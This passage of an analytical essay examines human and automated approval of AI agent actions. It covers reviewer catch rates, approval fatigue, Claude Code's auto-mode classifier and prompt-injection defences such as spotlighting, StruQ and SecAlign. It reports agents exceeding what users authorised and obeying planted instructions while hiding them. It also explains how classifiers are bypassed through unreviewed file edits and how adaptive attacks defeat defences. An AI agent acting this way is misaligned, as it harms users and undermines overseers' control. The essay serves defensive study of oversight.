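The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the idea to agents too, with separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But agreement among agents is weak evidence if they all use the same model or read the same false e-mail.

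Two human approvers can also make the same mistake. Suppose each misses 30% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of dangerous requests get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If the second person approves whatever the first has approved, 30% still do. The company can make their mistakes more independent by giving them different checks. The clerk could compare the invoice with the order while the finance manager phones Northmill, and neither would see the other's answer before giving their own. This takes more staff time, so it is better reserved for new accounts and large sums than used for every payment.

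### What a signature proves

A passkey is a cryptographic key pair whose private key stays under the control of the user's device or password manager. The reviewer can use a passkey to sign an approval, and anyone with the public key can later verify the signature. In *Agent Authenticator*, the agent also signs a message stating whether it is acting under a standing mandate or a person has approved this specific action. If a person has approved it, the message includes that person's signature. An auditor can then tell whether the finance manager approved the €4,800 payment itself or only a general rule months earlier.

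The organisation should keep this evidence with the rest of the decision record. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions, requires a signed receipt containing the action and its parameters, the identities involved, the policy that applied, the approver's decision and when it was made, and the outcome.

TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, by a product manager at Yubico, which profits from selling hardware security keys, argues that high-risk approvals should require a person to touch such a key. This would stop an attacker who has hijacked the agent or intercepted a text message from approving a payment remotely. The article also calls the resulting signature proof of human intent, which is an overstatement.

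The signature shows that someone used the finance manager's key to sign a particular fingerprint. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, a passkey device signs the data it receives but doesn't display it, so the reviewer depends on the screen to show the action being signed. Even if the screen is accurate, the signature doesn't prove that the manager read it, noticed the new account number or understood the risk, because a careless approval also produces a valid signature.

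The Directorate and its partners also recommend cryptographic signing of authorised commands, clear responsibility for errors, and regular tests of whether agents can get around human approval. Their recommendations on human approval don't cover what the reviewer should see, so an organisation could follow all of them and still use the poor request for Northmill's payment.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

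European law will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants but probably not an assistant that pays invoices. Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require approval of every action, but at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses.

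Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much or without checking it. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency. A provider might try to do this with a warning in the manual, but that does little for a reviewer whose screen shows "All details match". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also examine how hard it would be to enforce a duty about awareness.

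These rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I. Technical details were also unsettled when AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI regulator, issued its guideline on human oversight, because the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development.

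### Whether a model can infer what the user wants

Wang and colleagues argue in their May 2026 analysis that a language model alone can't reliably review an assistant's actions in place of a person. They reviewed 59 research papers, 21 deployed agent systems and 26 security plugins. Of the 21 systems, 16 let people limit the agent's scope (the tools, files or networks it can reach), 15 asked for approval at runtime, and 14 used written policies. None used intent anchoring, in which software compares each action with the user's original request without involving the user. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight papers proposed ways to do so.

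They give five reasons for keeping people involved:

1. Requests are imprecise. "Deal with the supplier's e-mail" could be read as permission to follow whatever the e-mail says.
2. Some of the necessary information isn't in the request, so even a perfect model couldn't work it out. The researchers cite a study in which letting agents ask questions raised task success by up to 74%.
3. An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it.
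4. A direct instruction leaves less to interpretation. Code can enforce "read only files in this folder" exactly, while a model would have to guess whether another file is relevant.
5. Companies building agents have independently settled on human controls.

The fifth reason, adoption, is the weakest, because companies may have chosen approval prompts for being easy to build or for making the user responsible. The researchers relied on public documentation, so they may have missed undisclosed automated checks. Industry practice may also have changed since they collected their data in April. In October, Kodathala and colleagues wrote that some deployed agents already use language models as automated approvers.

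The second reason is stronger, but it has a limit in the invoice case. The clerk knows they want to pay Northmill but doesn't know whether the account ending 4471 belongs to Northmill, and asking them again what they intend won't show whose account it is.

Wang and colleagues answer three objections. One is that better models will soon make human approval unnecessary. They reply that missing information and the exposure of a checking model to attack don't depend on how capable models are. This is convincing for missing information, although a better model may be better at noticing that it needs to ask. It is less convincing for attacks, because a model that is harder to mislead would be a better check, even if it could never be a perfect one. The researchers accept that models can help, citing a system that predicted users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and would use such systems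 to draft policies for people to edit. A system with that accuracy would get about one decision in seven wrong if it decided alone.

Another objection is that agents take more actions than people can review. Wang and colleagues agree that current approval prompts ask too much of users, but want to improve the prompts rather than remove the person. They cite browser warnings about insecure websites, which most users ignored until researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because users face much the same decision at each browser warning, while an agent may ask them to approve a payment, a file deletion and a meeting within one hour.

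The last objection is that the design of approval steps belongs to the study of user interfaces rather than security. Wang and colleagues answer that interface researchers often know little about attacks, while security researchers tend to assume that users read every warning. They haven't yet tested their proposals on users, so their figures measure how widely companies rely on approval but not how often a reviewer stops a dangerous action.

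## How often reviewers stop dangerous actions

A clear approval request for Northmill's payment helps only if the reviewer refuses it. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a catch rate of 13.6% for people and 89% for an automated classifier.

The August post announced that new sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, would start in auto mode, in which a language model instead of the user reviews the agent's actions. The change first applied to individual and team subscriptions. By mid-November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

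### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands.

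Anthropic gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. These testers would also have added little as a second check. In the table, they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%), well below their overall rate. Commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

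The 13.6% figure is a less reliable guide to how people review agents at work. A mistake couldn't damage anything the testers owned, and someone paid to finish a session has little reason to stop and investigate. The post doesn't list the commands or report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected. The rejection count matters because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption.

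The study found that when a raw command appears in the middle of other work, most people approve it even if it is plainly dangerous. It doesn't show how a finance manager would handle three requests a day, each displaying the old and new account numbers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate, would produce this kind of decline. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

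Fatigue also can't be the main explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands while they were still fresh. Earlier research on security warnings found similar behaviour. Hossain and colleagues cite Felt and colleagues' 2012 study of Android, which found that few users paid attention to permission screens or understood them. They also cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs without weighing the contents when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. A programmer who has approved forty file listings may treat the next prompt the same way, whatever the command.

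Automation bias adds to this, and it can affect even the first request of the day. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% were confident they could recognise the risks of AI. In some scenarios the technical experts did worse than others, which the researchers attribute to experts trusting the agent's process at the expense of examining its content. Participants were using an agent's work rather than approving single actions, so their 8.6% and the testers' 13.6% measure different things.

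Checking more carefully doesn't always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. An accounts clerk could make the same mistake by carefully comparing an invoice with a supplier record that the assistant has already changed.

If attention runs out, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

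r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. On a set of 125 coding actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions, those with the highest risk scores, let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful request under many harmless ones.

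Turan assumed the shape of the curve rather than measuring it on people, so the result follows partly from that assumption. Anthropic's figures support the downward slope but not the starting point, since the fresh testers were far below 100%. If a reviewer starts at 17%, cutting the number of requests can preserve only a little protection.

### What approval rates and flagged sessions add

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. The rate alone doesn't prove inattention. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refuses only dangerous actions will approve 99.99% of prompts.

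Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach, and a plan offers more to disagree with than a command that lists files. Users' settings are better evidence that they try to avoid prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

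The company also compared harm in real use, analyzing sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every level of severity.

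This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. They may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look worse even if the reviewers were careful.

The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions, perhaps because auto sessions run longer, the percentages would correspond to 6.3 harmful manual sessions and 7.2 harmful auto sessions per 10,000. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall. This is possible, since Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind.

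### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that only some actions reach the classifier. Tools that read or search files run without review, and so do commands covered by a user's own narrow rules. Edits to files inside the project directory also bypass the classifier, because developers can review them through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

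It works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a single yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. The model's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

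The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's justification for a bad action therefore can't influence the classifier, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. If an agent tries to post a file of passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block the call without seeing the page that led to it.

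In the clerk's invoice example, a classifier built this way would receive the clerk's request and the call that changes Northmill's account, but not the e-mail containing the new number. Unlike taint tracking, it couldn't tell whether the number came from a stranger or from the company's own files. It might still block the change because the clerk never mentioned a new account, or allow it as part of the request to "deal with the e-mail".

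When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Auto mode checks actions outside the agent, as zero trust requires, but the check relies on another language model, so it isn't deterministic.

That judgement gives great weight to the user's own words. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction came from the user's message. This is sensible if the user wrote the instruction, but a clerk who pasted a supplier's e-mail into the chat might give the supplier's instructions the same authority. Since the August update, Anthropic has meant the classifier to refuse certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, even when the user asks for them.

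### Why one test found that auto mode missed 81%

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent.

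With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

A month later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published an independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, with a much worse result. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

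Part of the difference comes from actions that the classifier never reviews. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent could open the file that listed the jobs and delete an entry. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary edit inside the project. The agent made 93 such edits in the test, 51 of them unsafe, and auto mode allowed all 93.

The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed, missing 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). The choice of cases matters most here because the wrong target looked almost the same as the right one, whereas a clearly dangerous command stands out from ordinary coding. Telling the targets apart required knowing who owned each job, which the user's messages and the command often didn't show.

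| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous maintenance requests | 142 | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues: only actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70.3% |

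Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult. They used one model, simulated systems and one run per request. A language model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. They didn't test human reviewers, so the 81% doesn't show that people would have done better.

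Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied examples of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on Apollo's artificial attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the new version would handle the ambiguous jobs. In a separate evaluation in the August post, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but that evaluation tested the models' own resistance as well as the classifier.

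Better information can matter more than a more capable reviewer. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' approval screen records which data each file came from and compares each action's effect with the user's stated restriction, without calling a language model. In a scripted test, it detected 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions.

The monitor detected 86.2% of violations spread over several steps. Without the links between files and their sources, detection fell to 60%. The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent does, which an organisation may not have when its agents use other companies' tools.

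### When almost every alert is false

False alarms can outnumber real alerts here, as they can with automatic shutdown. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and one is dangerous. With Anthropic's March figures, the classifier has an 83% chance of catching the dangerous action and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other 9,999, or about 40. The share of alerts that are real is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.004 × 9,999) ≈ 0.020,

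or about one in 49. The first stage alone catches more dangerous actions (93.4%) but flags 8.5% of harmless ones. It would raise about 850 false alarms, and only about one alert in 900 would be real. The second stage accepts some extra misses to avoid most of these.

One in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
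|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 40 | 1 in 49 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | about 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | about 2 in 3 |

Sending a classifier's alerts to a person can stop fewer dangerous actions than blocking them automatically. If every alert in the first row went to a person, "approve" would be the right answer 48 times out of 49. If that person caught dangerous actions at the testers' rate, the two checks together would stop only 11% of them (0.83 × 0.136), while the classifier could have blocked 83% by itself. A reviewer with 41 requests to read might do much better than one with 10,000, but would have to do very well to make review worthwhile compared with automatic blocking.

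Auto mode avoids this problem by blocking the action first and letting the agent try something else, so most false alarms lead to a retry and don't need a person's attention. This approach suits payments less well because, while a coding agent can often find another command, there may be no other way to pay an honest supplier who has changed banks.

### Experiments with better requests

People do catch more when the request gives them something to judge. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens in their experiment with 80 volunteers, each of whom used one screen for twelve decisions:

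| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, but participants took about twice as long and reported much more mental effort with the two fullest screens. A reviewer might sustain that effort for twelve decisions but not for two hundred. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

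Even with the worst screen, the volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were malicious, while the testers were busy with a coding task and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. An organisation whose reviewers rarely see an attack should expect a result closer to the testers', though neither study shows how close.

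A preregistered experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also found higher catch rates. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

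In a second group, a model approved some harmless actions and asked participants about the rest. This reduced the prompts from 18 to 10. The model asked about all seven excessive actions, so the share blocked still measures human judgement. Participants blocked 53.9% of them, so having fewer decisions to make didn't visibly improve their choices. The session lasted about eleven minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

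A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Choosing "never" for reading private information would have blocked every excessive action of that kind without obstructing the task, but only 10 of 35 participants did so.

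Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt they had a high degree of control, even the group that blocked least. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new review screen helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Li, Dai and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made the claim easy to check.

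A company therefore can't measure its catch rate by asking its reviewers how well they are doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The accounts department could occasionally insert a request to pay a supplier at a false account number, with the payment disabled, and record how often someone phones to verify it.

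## Safeguards in the prompt and the model

Reviewers have less to catch if an agent proposes fewer dangerous actions. Safeguards in the prompt and the model are meant to reduce these proposals by making the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. Some change the text that reaches the model, others change the model through training, and separate detectors scan the text.

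### Instructions and markings

A developer can start by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. For the accounts assistant, the developer might tell the model to take information from suppliers' e-mails but never obey requests in them. The e-mail stays as it was, and the model still produces an ordinary answer or tool call.

Warnings in the system prompt had little effect on early models. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,000 documents containing a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword, then had OpenAI models summarise the documents or answer questions about them. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the planted instruction about 60% of the time, and adding a warning to the system prompt barely changed that.

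The team, from Microsoft, had more success with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. The application transforms the text before adding it to the prompt, and the system prompt explains the transformation so that the model can recognise which words are data. The output is still an ordinary answer. A harmless sentence would reach the model in one of these forms:

| Form | What the model receives |
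|---|---|
| No marking | `The invoice is attached.` |
| Delimiting | `<<The invoice is attached.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^invoice^is^attached.` |
| Encoding (base64) | `VGhlIGludm9pY2UgaXMgYXR0YWNoZWQu` |

Delimiters roughly halved attack success with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but an attacker who knows which symbols the developer uses can include them in the message. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words. In the summarising test it reduced attack success from about 50% to 3.1%, without harming the model's results on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced attack success to zero, but GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models. These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the planted instruction was not designed to get around the marking.

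Google adapted the technique for Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an e-mail's sender, subject and body. Hines and colleagues thought of the marks as a signal of where text came from, but Google found that they worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, which made the model less likely to respond to those phrases. If Google is right, the protection depends on how the attacker words the instruction, and Google expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

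Plain instructions have done much better in recent tests. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents command-line tasks, such as debugging a program, and planted instructions in files, file names and program output. They tested safeguards with five models on the attacks and tasks where agents were most vulnerable. Without a safeguard, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. Explicit warnings in the prompt cut this to 14.3%, delimiters to 25.7%, and paraphrasing the untrusted text to 41.9%. However, paraphrasing made two of the models more vulnerable.

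Newer models may follow their system prompts more closely than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, although the two teams also used different wording and attacks. The warnings also affected how many tasks the models completed under attack. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks with the warnings, but Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. A developer therefore has to test the wording on the model that will be deployed.

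### Training a model to rank its instructions

Warnings in a prompt work only as reliably as the model follows the prompt over other text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train a model to do this. Each message is labelled by source, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output and the output of tools.

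The training changed the model's weights using two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, the team took a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split it into pieces and placed them at different ranks. The correct answer was still the whole poem. For conflicting instructions, they added a command at a lower rank and trained the model to answer as if the command weren't there. A separate model, rewarded whenever it confused the target model, wrote commands to insert into web search results.

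Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and reported that its protection against revealing the system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety rules, improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

For simplicity, the team decided that the model should ignore every instruction in a web page or tool output. In the accounts department, this would stop a hidden command to send out the supplier list. But the assistant would also ignore an honest supplier's request to send the receipt to a different address, even though a clerk who asks it to "deal with" the e-mail may well want that done. To handle such requests, the model has to judge which ones belong to the task, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

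Later work has made the ranking more detailed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats overriding a higher-ranked instruction as a more serious violation. Letting a web page get around the platform's safety rules therefore counts for more in training than letting it change the style of an answer.

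### StruQ and SecAlign

In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), the application supplies the developer's prompt and the untrusted data as two separate inputs. A front end joins them with reserved separators and deletes any copies of the separators from the data. It repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, because removing one copy can bring together the two halves of another.

This part is ordinary code, so an attacker cannot forge a separator. The model still has to learn that commands after the data separator don't count. Half of StruQ's training examples are unmodified, and most of the others have an extra instruction added to their data. Some also contain a fake answer to the real task, as if the model had already finished it. Training minimises

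L = −log p(y₊ | x),

where x is the input with the extra instruction, y₊ is the correct answer to the developer's prompt, and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer.

With the open model Llama-7B, the success rate of hand-written attacks fell from as high as 96% to at most 1%. Computer-optimised attacks were harder to stop. The success rate of one kind fell from 97% to 9%, but that of the strongest, which requires access to the model's internals, fell only from 97% to 58%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

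Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suspected that StruQ generalised poorly because the model saw only correct answers during training. They added y₋, the answer that obeys the injected instruction, and trained the model to prefer y₊. If p₀ is the probability before this training, the method increases

log [p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − log [p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)].

The first term grows when the correct answer becomes more likely, and subtracting the second term rewards the model for making the attacker's answer less likely. In the team's tests, no hand-written attack succeeded, and optimised attacks in most cases succeeded less than 10% of the time. SecAlign needs no human labelling, because the correct answer is always the one that responds to the developer's prompt.

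*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the training method for agents. It varies where the injected instruction appears and uses the model's own answers as training examples, so training changes less of the model's other behaviour. The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

### Detectors

A detector takes untrusted text and returns a label or a score. If the result looks suspicious, the application can remove the text, stop the task or add a warning, all without changing the main model. Anthropic uses the last option in Claude Code, where a probe scans web pages, files and tool outputs and adds a warning to the model's context when something resembles an injection. The model still receives the suspicious text, so the protection depends on the model heeding the warning. This probe complements the auto mode classifier, which never receives the tool outputs.

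Detection is hard because the same words can be harmless or malicious depending on who wrote them. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is ordinary when it comes from the account's owner but may be an attack when it appears in a document. A supplier's mailbox is full of legitimate requests such as "please pay by Friday", so a sensitive detector would flag much of the day's mail, while a lenient one might miss a politely worded fraud.

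In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, two widely used detectors, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, reduced attack success only from 58.2% to about 44%. Both were designed to detect harmful content in conversations, and a planted command to edit a settings file isn't harmful in that sense, so the result is weak evidence about detectors trained specifically on prompt injection. Aljumaily and colleagues combined marking with a detector on two small models. The larger model never proposed the attacker's action, but the smaller one still did in 12% of attempts.

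### A separation that the model has to learn

In the StruQ paper, Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in telephone networks. Early payphones signaled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600 Hz tone to the exchange over the same channel as the caller's voice. A hobbyist known as Captain Crunch discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, and used it to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel so that callers could not imitate them with sounds.

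Developers can't do the same with today's language models. StruQ gives the application two inputs, but its front end has to join them before they reach the model. The separators, marks and source labels all become tokens in the same sequence as the supplier's e-mail. Training can make the model very unlikely to obey a command in the data, but it can't rule this out the way a policy check rules out a payment above a fixed limit.

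A defence that stops most of a fixed set of attacks is not guaranteed to stop new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of the twelve.

### Evidence that newer models resist better

Some newer models are much harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from late 2025. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks, they worked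 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

The replay somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because it included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody had yet tailored one to Gemini 3 Pro. But the competition's conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models the competition tested, helped write the paper.

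Every model had some successful attacks against it, including a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model. Even a rate of 0.5% can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, this is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

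Newer models don't always do better. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 19 models without safeguards, and a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 67.5% |
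| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 92.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's fairly low rate probably reflects its limited ability, since an agent that fails at most ordinary tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too. GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against counting this as resistance because a spending limit cut its runs short.

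Their records also suggest that a capable model can fail because it mistakes the planted instruction for a necessary step in its task. GPT-5 often did this and carried out the instruction along with the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user would usually have had little reason to suspect anything.

These percentages also depend on the software around the model. When the team repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex, only 22.4% worked again. An organisation therefore can't expect a model's published rate to hold in its own product.

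Testing with a fixed set of attacks can also rank models in the wrong order. *AgentCanary* (2026) scored agents on direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the agent instead of hiding text in a document. With fixed attacks, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 73.7. When the attacks adapted to the agent's behaviour, GPT-5.4 fell to 63.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 79.7.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

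The strongest evidence for the newest models comes from a July 2026 evaluation by Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or enabling financial fraud. Anthropic published the results in its August post on auto mode:

| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
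|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with automatic review | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | No review | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The second row is the most informative about the models themselves. If the average covers the same three Claude models, 0.09% corresponds to about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack without any review, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. Automatic review made a larger visible difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

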